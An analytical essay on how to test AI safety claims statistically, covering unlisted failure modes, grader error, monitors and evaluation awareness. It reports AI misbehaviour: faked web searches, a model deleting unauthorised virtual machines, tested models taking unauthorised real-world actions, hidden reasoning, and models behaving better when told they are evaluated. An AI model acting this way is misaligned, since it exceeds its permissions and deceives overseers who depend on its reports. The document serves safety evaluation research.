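For example, a regulator considers only two models of a chatbot, both with independent trials. In one, it fails once in 10,000 replies, as the developer claims, and in the other it fails once in 1,000. In reality, the chatbot works perfectly except in very long conversations. These supply 3% of replies, and 1 in 100 of those replies fails. The overall failure rate is 3 in 10,000, so both models are wrong. If failures arrive at exactly that rate, the regulator's calculations go as follows:

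| Trials | Failures | Odds favouring 1 in 10,000 over 1 in 1,000 | p-value for the developer's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 6 | 66 to 1 | 0.017 |
| 50,000 | 15 | 35,000 to 1 | 0.0002 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 1.2 billion to 1 | 0.0000003 |

The regulator becomes practically certain of a rate that is a third of the true one. For replies in long conversations, the accepted rate is too low by a factor of 100. More data make the error worse, because the posterior settles on the listed hypothesis closest to the truth. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes this behaviour for independent data. It measures closeness by relative entropy, which here is the average evidence per trial favouring the truth over a given hypothesis. Averaging the two models doesn't protect against the error either because, as Gelman and Yao explain, Bayesian model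 averaging puts all its weight on a single model with enough data, even if every model is wrong.

The p-values show that something is wrong, but not that long conversations are the cause. They show this here only because the grader recognised and counted the failures.

### The catch-all hypothesis

An obvious remedy is to end the list with "something else is going on", which philosophers of statistics call the catch-all hypothesis. *G.A. Barnard* (2017), a post on Mayo's blog, reprints an exchange about it published in 1962. The statistician George Barnard objected that Bayesians need a complete list of hypotheses and that nobody ever has one. Leonard Savage replied that Bayesians can always complete the list by adding "something else", whose probability is usually very small, though perhaps poorly defined.

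Barnard asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads if the hypothesis "something else" is true. There is no answer, because that hypothesis is too vague to predict anything. "The chatbot has a failure mode we haven't listed" has the same problem. It might make 6 failures in 20,000 trials very likely or almost impossible, depending on the failure mode. Without a probability for that result under the unlisted failure mode, Bayes' theorem can't produce a posterior for any hypothesis on the list.

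Lindley answered that a posterior is conditional on nothing new turning up, and that Bayesians will include a new hypothesis if someone proposes one. He was willing to give the unlisted hypotheses a probability of ε, but Barnard pointed out that ε could be anything up to 1. E. S. Pearson suggested that people know at the start that their probabilities are conditional but forget it by the time they reach the answer. His remark applies well to safety claims, because "We are 99% confident that the system is safe" usually means 99% confident if the list of failure modes is complete, and few readers will supply that condition themselves.

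Wenmackers and Romeijn recount that the philosopher Abner Shimony accepted the catch-all but proposed in 1970 not giving its prior a number. He also wanted Bayesians to be open to new ideas, and in *Vindication* he defends what he calls the tempering condition, that any seriously proposed hypothesis should get a prior high enough to give it a chance of acceptance. He admits that "seriously proposed" is imprecise, and suggests favouring proposals made in circumstances that have produced good hypotheses before. A regulator following this advice would give real weight to a failure mode suggested by an experienced red-teamer, even if the developer thought it far-fetched.

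In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, Wesley Salmon argues that the probability of data under the catch-all is intractable because calculating it would require guessing how science will develop. He avoids the problem by comparing only specific theories. The catch-all cancels out of the ratio between two posteriors, so the regulator could calculate the odds in the table without it. But such odds show only which of two hypotheses is better supported, not whether either is likely to be true.

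#### Bringing in a new hypothesis

The problem of new theories is how to update one's beliefs when someone thinks of a hypothesis that had not been considered. Wenmackers and Romeijn illustrate the problem with a food inspector who believes that each dish has a 1% chance of salmonella in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. She tests five dishes, and all are positive. If she initially thought the two kinds of kitchen equally likely, the odds are now about 3 million to 1 that the kitchen is careless. But even in a careless kitchen, the probability of five positives out of five is only about 3 in 10,000. It then occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated, which would make every result positive.

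In their method, the inspector takes the new hypothesis and its prior out of the catch-all. The odds between the old hypotheses stay at 3 million to 1, and she can now assess how probable the old evidence is under the new hypothesis. Even if she gives contaminated strips a prior of only 1 in 1,000, the five results raise their probability to about 86%, provided she ignores whatever remains in the catch-all. *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) examines the danger of dropping implausible alternatives. Leaving one out may barely change the prior but greatly change how probable the data seem.

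The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* give a medical version, in which the discovery of a disease adds a possible cause of patients' symptoms that doctors had previously left in the catch-all. An AI developer who discovers a new failure mode is in a similar position and should reconsider old transcripts as well as new ones. The new prior is the weak point, because the inspector chose hers after seeing the results and no rule prevents her from choosing one that gives the answer she wants.

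#### Can a tester do without the catch-all?

Mayo argues that testers don't need it, because they test narrow claims one at a time. If the claim is that a rate is at most 1 in 10,000, its denial is that the rate is higher, not that any other theory might be true. In the comments on *G.A. Barnard*, Mayo says that if a good experiment rules out a light-deflection effect smaller than some value, it also rules out every theory that predicts a smaller effect, including theories nobody has invented yet.

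This works well for the failure rate of a named category. For example, an evaluator can test how often a system lies about tools without knowing why it lies. Michael Lew, another commenter, objects that the test's error rates also depend on a statistical model and become irrelevant if that model is wrong. In AI testing, a hidden correlation between trials can make the statistical model wrong.

The reply is less useful for a broad claim such as "this system is safe", because no finite set of narrow tests covers every way it could be false. Roberts (2013) similarly argues in *Coping With Severe Test Anxiety* that Mayo has not shown convincingly how her approach can handle high-level scientific theories. An evaluator who has tested 20 categories can make 20 well-supported statements, but inferring that the whole system is safe takes a separate argument that the list of categories is complete.

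### Categories invented after the fact

Evaluators could instead read the transcripts without a list and write down whatever looks wrong. This is a good way to discover failure modes, but it is unreliable for testing a claim because some oddities will look significant by chance. Suppose a reader might notice 500 independent kinds of oddity, each with a 1% chance of looking significant by luck alone. The reader will then find at least one such oddity 99% of the time. A Bonferroni correction would solve this if the evaluator knew to divide the significance threshold by 500, but nobody can count all the categories a reader might have invented.

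Joseph Weber announced in the late 1960s that he had detected gravitational waves. Mayo recounts critics' suspicion that he had searched his data for striking patterns and only then decided what a wave should look like. If the effect had been real, other researchers should have found it in their analyses too, but they didn't.

Developers can misuse the same freedom to hide a problem. Mayo (2025), in *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?*, describes "fairness hacking", in which an auditor tries different sensitive attributes or fairness measures until discrimination appears or vanishes. In the running example, 6 failures in one category contradict the claim of "at most 1 in 10,000". If the developer splits that category in two after seeing the results, with 3 failures in each half and the same limit applied to both, neither half contradicts the claim.

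A long search through data doesn't make a finding suspicious when the effect is already known to be real. After doctors knew that thalidomide caused birth defects, researchers tried one animal species after another until they found that rabbits showed the effect. Similarly, if a chatbot has definitely harmed someone, engineers can search its logs as hard as they like for the cause.

#### Discover in one half, confirm in the other

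The standard remedy is to split the transcripts in half. The evaluator reads one half freely, writes a definition of the new failure category, and counts the failures that fit it in the other half. The p-value from the second half is valid because those transcripts were not used to choose the category. Repeated prompts and near-copies have to stay in the same half, or the evaluator will find the same failure again on the same prompt and mistake it for confirmation.

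When failures are rare, using half the trials to discover failure categories and the other half to test them makes a false claim harder to reject. Suppose a developer claims that no unlisted failure mode occurs more than once in 100,000 trials, and the evaluator has 20,000 trials. If someone had named the category in advance, 2 failures across all the trials would be enough to reject the claim at the 5% level. With a split, the evaluator must see at least 1 failure in the first half to discover the category, and then 2 more in the second half to reject the claim.

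| True rate of the new failure mode | Chance of rejecting the claim if someone named the category in advance | Chance after an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 15 in 100,000 | 80% | 34% |
| 5 in 100,000 | 26% | 4% |

The loss of power is negligible for a common failure, but for a rare one it would be better to use all 20,000 trials for discovery and then run new trials for confirmation. At a rate of 15 failures per 100,000 trials, another 20,000 trials would restore the 80% power.

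The reserved half also loses its value if evaluators keep going back to it with revised categories. Machine-learning competitions guard against this by basing the final ranking on a hidden part of the test data. The computer scientist Ben Recht told Mayo that he doesn't see contestants overfitting the visible part in practice, although his own analysis suggests they could. He admits he doesn't know why they don't. This is somewhat reassuring about prediction contests, but much less so about a developer with a safety claim to defend.

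### When one observation is enough

Some claims can be refuted without a p-value. Salmon's example is Galileo's discovery that Venus goes through a broad range of phases, from a thin crescent to a nearly full disc. This range had zero probability under Ptolemy's system, so observing it on one planet was enough to refute the theory. Similarly, one working piece of malware refutes the claim that a model can't write any, provided the evaluator has confirmed that it works.

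An observation contradicts a claim only if it meets the claim's conditions. Copernicus's theory seemed to be refuted because the stars should appear to shift as the Earth moves, and the best astronomers saw no shift. The theory survived because the stars are so distant that the shift was too small for them to see. A developer may also have a good excuse, such as that the malware came from a version with its safeguards removed. But the developer should have to show this by testing the version named in the claim, since developers could defend almost any claim if excuses needed no evidence.

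One observed failure does not refute a claim that such failures are *rare*. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, an evaluator has an 86% chance of seeing at least one failure in 20,000 trials. If the rate is 1 in a million, the chance is 2%, so seeing one is some evidence against a claim that the rate is that low. In a deployment with a billion replies, a failure that occurs once in 100 million will still happen about ten times. An alarming screenshot from a popular chatbot therefore proves that the failure is possible but provides very little evidence of how often it occurs.

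If a developer says that its 20 categories cover every way the system can fail, one clear example of an unmodelled failure mode refutes the claim. The evaluator can define the new category after reading the transcript, because the argument doesn't rely on a p-value. One example can't refute OpenAI's more cautious prediction that no new type would reach a rate of about 3 in 100,000. If a new type occurred at exactly that rate, a sample of 20,000 replies would have a 45% chance of containing at least one case.

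### A guarantee that needs the truth on the list

Bengio and colleagues propose a safeguard that would estimate the risk of each action before an AI system takes it. The safeguard maintains a probability distribution over theories of how the world works, and each theory gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. Averaging these probabilities could be dangerous if the correct theory is in the minority, so the safeguard uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

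To decide which theories are plausible, it ranks them by posterior probability and keeps each theory that satisfies

its posterior ≥ α × (its posterior + the posteriors of all higher-ranked theories)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept

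The probability that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ, even if the data aren't independent, so the safeguard is unlikely to discard it. The proof uses Ville's inequality, the result behind the betting tests.

If the true theory has a prior of zero, no positive α meets the condition, so the guarantee doesn't hold. Even with a positive prior, a developer who doesn't know which theory is true can't be sure that α is small enough.

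Bengio and colleagues tested the safeguard in a simple game. An agent chose among ten actions whose average rewards depended on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones, and any reward above a set limit caused an explosion that ended the game. Each of the 1,024 possible strings was a theory with the same prior, so the true theory was always included. A 95% guarantee would require α below about 1 in 20,000. With α close to zero, the safeguard blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the theories. The safeguard can therefore greatly reduce the agent's reward even when its assumption is true.

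*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on an online forum, objects that for a system with open-ended uses, nobody can verify the assumption that the list contains a correct theory of the world. Doing so would mean checking that the system understands every relevant way of causing harm, which is the problem the guarantee was supposed to solve. The note accepts the theorem and praises the paper for stating its assumption openly.

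The objection seems right for general-purpose AI, though a developer might satisfy the assumption in a narrow setting with few possible theories. Bengio and colleagues had already listed a possible way around it as an open problem. They suggested deriving bounds from partial explanations, much as people imagine what could go wrong without modelling the whole world. Using the closest available theory is not enough, because it can be badly wrong about harm, as the regulator's theory was about long conversations.

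If a system with this safeguard caused a harm that every plausible theory had rated as very unlikely, the theorem would still be correct. The harm would be evidence against the developer's assumption that the true theory was on the list, or that α was small enough to keep it there.

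## What can be tested about failure modes nobody listed?

Evaluators can search a large sample of transcripts for kinds of failure that nobody has imagined, even though they can't write grading rules for them. If they find none, they can calculate how common a new kind of failure could be without appearing in the sample. For example, in OpenAI's deployment simulation study, Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 2.9 in 100,000 or more.

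### Where the threshold comes from

A failure is only new relative to a fixed list. In the study's method, an automated auditor first searches the simulated conversations for unfamiliar misbehaviour. The team adds anything of interest to its list and then freezes the list, which had 20 categories for GPT-5.4. After release, the team also audited real conversations. A behaviour counted as new if adjudicators, using a rubric the team had registered in advance, could not fit it into any category.

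The result depends on how broadly adjudicators read the categories. If calculator hacking had lacked its own category, a generous adjudicator might have put it under "lying about tools", and it would not have counted as new. Registering the rubric at least prevents a developer from broadening the categories after seeing the results.

The team also had to choose three numbers. They assumed that the audit would recognise any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred at least 10 times in the sample, and that there were at most 10 new kinds. They accepted a 5% chance of missing any kind common enough to violate the prediction. Splitting that 5% among 10 kinds, as in a Bonferroni correction, leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold is the lowest rate θ at which

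P(fewer than 10 occurrences) = Σ C(*N*, *k*) · θ^*k* · (1 − θ)^(*N* − *k*) ≤ 0.05/10, summing over *k* from 0 to 9

where *N* is the sample size, about 700,000. A kind that occurs 10 times on average has a 46% chance of occurring fewer than 10 times. The chance falls to 7% at an average of 15 and to 0.5% at an average of 20. The threshold is therefore 20/700,000, or about 2.9 per 100,000.

This test reverses the burden of proof by taking as its null hypothesis that some new kind does reach the threshold. The team can reject that hypothesis if every new kind occurs fewer than 10 times. Finding a new kind 15 times would have neither demonstrated nor contradicted the prediction. For a single kind, contradicting the prediction at the 5% level would take 29 occurrences.

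The audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found no new kind of failure. If the assumptions hold, that is good evidence for the prediction. However, a kind of failure with a rate just below the threshold would still occur nearly 29,000 times in a billion replies.

### Which assumptions matter most

The table shows how the threshold changes when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Threshold per 100,000 replies |
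|---|---|
| As registered | 2.9 |
| Up to 100 new kinds | 3.4 |
| Up to 1,000 new kinds | 3.9 |
| Auditor recognises a kind from one occurrence | 0.8 |
| Auditor needs 100 occurrences | 18 |
| Auditor notices half of all occurrences | 5.7 |
| Auditor notices a tenth of all occurrences | 29 |

The result hardly depends on the seemingly arbitrary limit of 10 new kinds, because the chance of missing a kind falls very quickly as that kind becomes more common. But the threshold applies to each kind separately. If there were 1,000 new kinds, each occurring once in 100,000 replies, one reply in 100 could be a new kind of failure without any single kind reaching the threshold.

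The auditor's ability matters much more. The last two rows assume that it misses occurrences at random, so it will eventually catch any failure that is common enough. But an auditor that doesn't classify a behaviour as a failure will miss every occurrence, however common the behaviour is. Suppose there are ten new kinds of failure and the auditor has an independent 10% chance of being blind to each. There is then a 65% chance that it will miss at least one kind entirely, and a larger sample won't lower that chance.

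The search was also narrower than "no new failures" would suggest, because OpenAI looked only for new *misaligned* behaviours, such as new ways of deceiving the user. The prediction did not cover new types of harmful content, or anything that happened only in the enterprise and API traffic that the study excluded.

### The one known success

The best evidence that the audit works comes from calculator hacking, the faked web searches that first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later audited a simulated deployment of that model and concluded that the audit would have revealed the behaviour before release. This is encouraging because replaying an older model's conversation with a newer model can bring out behaviour that the older model never showed there.

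Williams and colleagues describe this as only "limited positive evidence" of the audit's sensitivity, because it rests on one fairly common behaviour. One success in one attempt is weak evidence, since an auditor that recognised only 1 in 20 new kinds of behaviour would still have a 5% chance of succeeding. The team also already knew about the behaviour when they ran this check.

A developer could test its auditor more thoroughly by removing known categories from the list one at a time and checking whether the auditor rediscovers them. If it rediscovered all 20, the developer could be 95% confident that it recognises at least 86% of categories like these. The developer would need 598 successes in a row to show with the same confidence that the auditor misses at most 0.5%, the figure in OpenAI's calculation. Known categories are also probably easier to recognise than unknown ones, since someone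 has already recognised them.

### Estimating the share of unseen kinds

The threshold limits how common any one new kind can be. Good–Turing estimation addresses all the unseen kinds together. The mathematician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, and *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to his work with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen:

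chance of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

Suppose an evaluator collects 500 failures and sorts them into kinds without using a fixed list. If 12 of those kinds occur only once, the chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about 12/500, or 2.4%.

To see why this works, imagine that the evaluator collects one more failure, shuffles all 501 and looks at the last one. It is of a new kind, compared with the other 500, exactly when its kind occurs only once in the whole pile. Every failure is equally likely to end up last, so the chance of this is the share of the pile that consists of kinds seen once. *Forking* (2026), a study of overfitting in language models, gives the exact version:

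Σ *pᵢ* · (1 − *pᵢ*)^*n* = E[*f*₁(*n* + 1)] / (*n* + 1)

Here *pᵢ* is the probability that a failure is of kind *i*, and *f*₁(*n* + 1) is the number of kinds seen exactly once in *n* + 1 failures. The left side is the average chance that failure number *n* + 1 is of a new kind. An evaluator with only *n* failures uses *f*₁(*n*)/*n* instead, which makes little difference when *n* is large.

The estimate is rough when few kinds have appeared only once. If 6 more kinds appeared exactly twice in the example, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 4.3%. That range includes 1%, so the evaluator couldn't contradict a developer who claimed that 99% of future failures will be of kinds already seen. Guarantees that hold for any mixture of kinds are much looser. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews one under which 500 failures show only that the true chance of a new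 kind is probably within about 9 percentage points of its expected value.

The estimate is more useful when combined with a failure rate. If the system fails once in 10,000 replies, and each failure has a 2.4% chance of being a kind absent from the sample, then about 2.4 of every million replies will be such failures.

#### When there are no failures to sort

An evaluator who has seen no failures can sort all the system's behaviour into kinds rather than counting failures. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this idea to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer tests another program with automatically generated inputs. It treats each kind of program behaviour as an ecologist would treat a species. In one example, a fuzzer ran for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a program that handles images. Its 973 million inputs took 5,392 different paths through the code, and none caused a crash.

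If no input has caused a crash so far, the first crash will be a new kind of behaviour. The chance that the next input causes a crash is therefore no greater than the chance that it shows any new behaviour. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends using the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of new behaviour as an upper bound on the chance of a crash.

For a language model, the bound depends on whether the evaluator's sorting would treat a failure as a separate kind. A crash is easy to distinguish from normal operation, but the evaluator could easily group a confident but dangerous medical answer with thousands of good ones, which would make the bound far too optimistic.

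#### When the estimate misleads

Repeated trials can make the estimate too low. If the evaluator runs every prompt twice and each failure happens both times, no kind of failure will appear exactly once, and the estimate will be zero. Counting each prompt once avoids this. *Forking* found that the estimate was also too low for data pooled from many different contexts, although it correctly tracked how novelty changed with frequency.

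The estimate also depends on how the evaluator defines a kind of failure. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) examines data from wearable sensors that recognise activities such as walking. One dataset had 14 kinds of situation when they were defined by activity alone. Adding the sensor's tilt made 44, and adding the intensity of movement made 78. Under a still finer definition, about 95% of the probability lay in situations that had occurred fewer than five times. Splitting failures finely enough can therefore make almost every failure look new, while using a few broad kinds can bring the estimate close to zero. To prevent this, the evaluator should write the sorting rules before looking at the failures.

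The most serious problem arises when the possible failures change. Böhme's statistics assume that the frequencies stay roughly constant, but many fuzzers concentrate on inputs similar to ones that recently produced something new. Ten minutes into one run, the fuzzer had executed 70.5% of the program's statements. A related formula predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes, but the true figure was 83.3%. Böhme attributes the jump to the fuzzer's adaptive search.

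Human attackers search adaptively as well. Someone who discovers a new way around a chatbot's safeguards may expose a whole family of failures that ordinary conversations provide no information about. New capabilities have a similar effect. A chatbot without a web browser can't commit calculator hacking, so a sample of its failures can't be used to estimate how often it will do so once it has a browser. Böhme says the estimates hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate, just as an ecologist's net can't catch species smaller than its mesh. After a major update, an evaluator should start a new sample.

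Even a correct estimate describes only how often new kinds of failure occur. A 2.4% chance that the next failure is of a new kind may be trivial if the new kinds are odd formatting, but alarming if one of them is sabotage.

### Tests that need no list of failures

#### Comparing whole outputs

An evaluator can compare everything a new model writes with what an older, trusted model writes, as the behavioural shift tests described earlier do. A difference may reveal a failure mode nobody has listed. But these tests miss any failure that both models share, and they are unlikely to detect rare ones. Suppose a new version gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 replies and otherwise behaves exactly like the old version. A sample of 1,000 replies has about a 90% chance of containing no dangerous advice, and would then be indistinguishable from a sample of the old version's replies. With a sample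 of that size, no test with a 5% false-positive rate can detect the change more than about 14% of the time.

A correct result of "no shift" can also mislead. Pal and colleagues point out that even if the mix of situations hasn't changed, a system may be unreliable in many rare situations that its developer never sampled properly. Methods that flag unusual inputs one by one also don't show how much of the system's use falls in such situations.

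#### Counting all harm, whatever the cause

A grader can rate how bad an outcome was without identifying the kind of failure that produced it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that rates misbehaviour in simulated coding sessions from 0 to 4. Level 3 is for actions that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. Level 4 is for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan, which OpenAI had seen only in artificial tests of the monitor.

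A grader can apply the level 3 definition to actions that no one listed. For example, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on those. An evaluator can count this as serious without having a category for deleting the wrong machines.

In the simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol took level 3 actions more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real use by its own staff.

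Severity counts also miss some harms. OpenAI's monitor looks for misaligned behaviour, largely by reading the model's reasoning, so it may not flag an honest mistake that does great damage. A standard based on what the user would object to can miss harmful output that the user wants, such as working malware. The counts also leave out harm that happens weeks later, outside the transcript.

Common failures can also hide a new kind of failure in the total. GPT-5.4's observed rates for its 20 categories add up to about 1,440 per 100,000 replies. In 700,000 replies, that would be roughly 10,100 failures if none fell into two categories, and chance alone would typically move the total up or down by about 100. A new kind of failure at OpenAI's threshold would add only 20. For an evaluator to have an 80% chance of noticing the increase, the new kind would have to occur about 36 times per 100,000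 replies, which is roughly the rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. Counting only severe harms makes a new kind easier to notice because there are fewer other failures to hide it.

#### Watching the assumptions

Every safety claim depends on assumptions, and an evaluator can often test these before any harm occurs. OpenAI's forecasts, for example, depend on a simulation reproducing how the model behaves in the real product. OpenAI checked this for GPT-5.5, as it had for GPT-5.4, by replaying the model's own conversations. It also calculated a band that would contain about 90% of the errors if chance were their only cause.

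For disallowed content, the median error was a factor of 1.2, and most errors were consistent with chance. For misaligned behaviour, the median error was a factor of 1.5, and several errors were too large for chance to explain. The assumption was therefore false for some categories. This gives reason to doubt what the simulation implies about unlisted failures too, without anyone having to identify one.

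Another assumption is that a model's written reasoning will reveal its misbehaviour. OpenAI tests whether models can follow instructions about how to reason, such as avoiding certain words, because a model that can do this might also be able to hide its intentions. When the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) long, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 1.3% of the time and GPT-5.5 0.4%. OpenAI treats this measure as an early warning. The rate is still low, and it could contradict a safety claim only if the developer had said beforehand how high it may go.

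Testing the assumptions behind a safety claim is more efficient than testing for individual failures, because one broken assumption can reveal many failures nobody listed. But someone has to write the assumptions down, and the one that fails may have seemed too obvious to mention. An assumption can also fail without causing any harm, so evidence that one has failed should lead to an investigation before anyone withdraws the claim.

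### Can new evidence contradict a case that expects surprises?

Some researchers want safety cases to state from the start that their lists of hazards are incomplete. In January 2026, Lee and colleagues proposed reusable patterns for AI safety cases, including one that bases the argument on "discovery-driven evaluation". They argue that an AI safety case can't stay much the same until the next design change, as a traditional one does, partly because a supplier may update the model without telling the company that uses it.

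In Lee and colleagues' approach, developers keep searching for new abilities and failures through evaluations, stress tests and deliberate attacks. What they find changes the claims the safety case must support. The case also links its claims to live measurements so it can change with the system. Lee and colleagues envisage software that updates the case after each round of testing, a validator that government bodies or accredited outsiders would use to check it, and a registry of approved versions.

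It is more honest for a developer to say that it expects to find new failure modes and will respond to them than to claim a complete list, but this makes the safety case harder to contradict. One new failure mode refutes a claim of completeness, but if the developer said it expected such discoveries, the same finding looks like a sign that the process is working. The developer could keep revising the case after every unpleasant surprise without ever changing its conclusion that the system is safe.

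A safety case can still be tested on failure modes nobody listed if it includes claims about how they are discovered. If a developer claims that its own testing finds at least 90% of new failure modes before users do, and users are the first to find 4 of the next 10, the p-value is about 0.013, which is evidence against the claim. A developer could also claim that severe new failure modes are discovered at most once a quarter on average. Four in one quarter would contradict that, with a p-value of about 0.019, if the discoveries are independent. The second claim needs a stated amount of searching, since a developer can reduce the number of discoveries by searching less. The developer should also state which discovery, or how much total harm, would make it withdraw the system.

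Frequent updates can make even a precise claim impossible to check. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5, then changed its simulation so much that it could no longer compare them fairly with what happened. It says it will prioritize making such comparisons possible in future. A registry of old safety cases would help outsiders check them only if developers also kept the old graders and simulation software running long enough to measure the results.

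## What else could produce a conflict, or hide one?

Every test of a safety claim relies on assumptions that are not part of the claim. In the running example, 6 failures in 20,000 trials contradict a claimed rate of 1 in 10,000 only if the grader labelled the trials correctly, the evaluator tested the system the claim describes, and the system behaved as it would in ordinary use. If any of these assumptions is wrong, a true claim can look false, or a false one true, as can also happen when trials are clustered.

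### Grader error

Suppose the grader wrongly flags 2 of every 10,000 harmless replies. Over 20,000 trials, it would raise about 4 false alarms. A system exactly at the claimed limit would add about 2 real failures, so about 6 flags would be expected even if the claim is true. The chance of 6 or more flags is then 55%, compared with 1.7% for a perfect grader.

Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless trials that it correctly passes (99.98% here). If the true failure rate is *p*, then

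expected share flagged = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

corrected rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 80%, the 6 flagged cases imply a true rate of about 1.25 in 10,000. To test a claim instead of estimating a rate, *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) puts the claimed limit into the first formula and compares the result with the share flagged. At the limit of 1 in 10,000, the formula gives an expected 2.8 flags in 10,000, and the p-value for 6 flags is 0.49.

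The correction works well when failures are common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, used a classifier with 82.5% sensitivity and 94.2% specificity. The classifier flagged 26.1% of the add-ons, and the corrected figure was 26.5%. In the running example, where failures are much rarer, the same classifier would on average raise nearly 1,200 false alarms and catch fewer than 2 real failures. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for harm to pregnancies, warns that the corrected count becomes meaningless when the rate is near 1 in 1,000, unless specificity is almost perfect.

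The false-alarm rate also has to be estimated, so Feng and colleagues widen their test's margin to allow for the uncertainty. If people checked 1,000 harmless replies to estimate a false-alarm rate of 2 in 10,000, the standard error would be about 4.5 in 10,000, more than four times the claimed failure rate. Reducing the standard error to a fifth of the claimed failure rate would take about half a million checked replies.

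For rare failures, it takes much less work to have people check every flagged case, preferably mixed with unflagged ones so that they don't know which is which. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) expects people to do this unless an automated scanner is nearly perfect. The conflict disappears if only 2 of the 6 flagged failures are real. If all 6 are real, any others that the grader missed only strengthen the case against the developer.

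Missed failures matter most when the result looks good. If the grader catches half of all failures, 29,956 trials without a flag show that the failure rate is below about 2 in 10,000, rather than the 1 in 10,000 that a perfect grader would support. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges that check transaction agents, includes a dataset on which the judge reported no defects. It concludes that such a result can't put a limit on the true defect rate without separate human labels.

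Measuring a grader's sensitivity requires known failures, which are hard to find when failures are rare. A grader that catches 18 of 20 known failures has an estimated sensitivity of 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 68% to 99%. An evaluator can plant artificial failures to get a larger sample, though these may be easier to spot than real ones.

A grader's accuracy can also change from one model to the next. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured it with Youden's *J* (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). On biology questions, one AI judge had a *J* of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3, which is barely better than guessing. Correcting one model's score with the judge's error rates on the other could make the better model look worse, with apparently high confidence. A developer that checked its grader on the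 last model should therefore check it again on the new one.

### Did the evaluator test the system in the claim?

In July 2026, models that AISI was testing for hacking ability took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. To measure what the models could do, AISI had given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. AISI notes that the public doesn't get the models in this form. The incident therefore can't contradict a claim about how often the public product fails, but it could contradict a claim about how the model itself behaves, with or without filters.

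An evaluator can match the test to the claim as follows:

1. Copy the claim word for word, and note the model version, users, tools, safeguards and grading rule it covers.
2. Write down the same details for the evaluation, including how hard the evaluator tried to provoke failures.
3. For each difference, judge whether it would raise or lower the failure rate.
4. Rerun some trials under the claim's conditions, removing one difference at a time if the budget allows.
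5. If an important difference remains, report the result only for the conditions tested.

The third step sometimes resolves the question without new trials. If the system failed too often even on prompts that were easier than ordinary use, the results count against the claim. If the prompts were harder than ordinary use, a low failure count supports the claim, but a high one may not contradict it.

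A developer can abuse scope matching by narrowing the claim after a bad result. It might say that the claim never covered long conversations, a particular language, or users who attach files. Suppose the 6 failures fell at random among ten equally large groups of users, and the developer can exclude one group afterwards. The chance that some group contains at least 2 of the failures is 85%. Excluding that group leaves at most 4 failures in 18,000 trials, which gives a p-value of about 0.11 or higher, so the conflict disappears even though the system is no safer.

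The best protection against disputes over what a claim covers is to date the claim and state its exclusions. When a claim doesn't mention a condition, deciding case by case whether the claim covers it favours whoever argues last, so a regulator should read the claim as an ordinary user would. A version narrowed later may well be true, but it is a new claim and needs new data.

### Does the model know it is being tested?

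Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it by asking separate copies of GPT-5.2 whether complete transcripts of the model's work came from a test or from real use. The copies classed 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. They relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

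These figures show that GPT-5.2 can recognise a traditional test when asked. They don't show that it was thinking about being tested while it worked, or that it behaved any better as a result. Its written reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test in 27% of the scheming evaluations but in none of the capability tests, although the copies had recognised nearly all of those too.

A model's failure to mention that it is being tested is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activity of six open models distinguished tests from ordinary conversations. This signal barely predicted whether a model would mention being tested, with a correlation below 0.19 in every case.

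The evidence on whether awareness of being evaluated changes a model's behaviour is mixed. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Faking*, told models they were undergoing a safety evaluation, then gave them harmful requests. DeepSeek-V3's share of safe replies rose from 55% to 100%, and Mistral Large's from 3% to 78%, while some small models hardly changed. But an explicit announcement is a much stronger cue than a suspicious-looking prompt.

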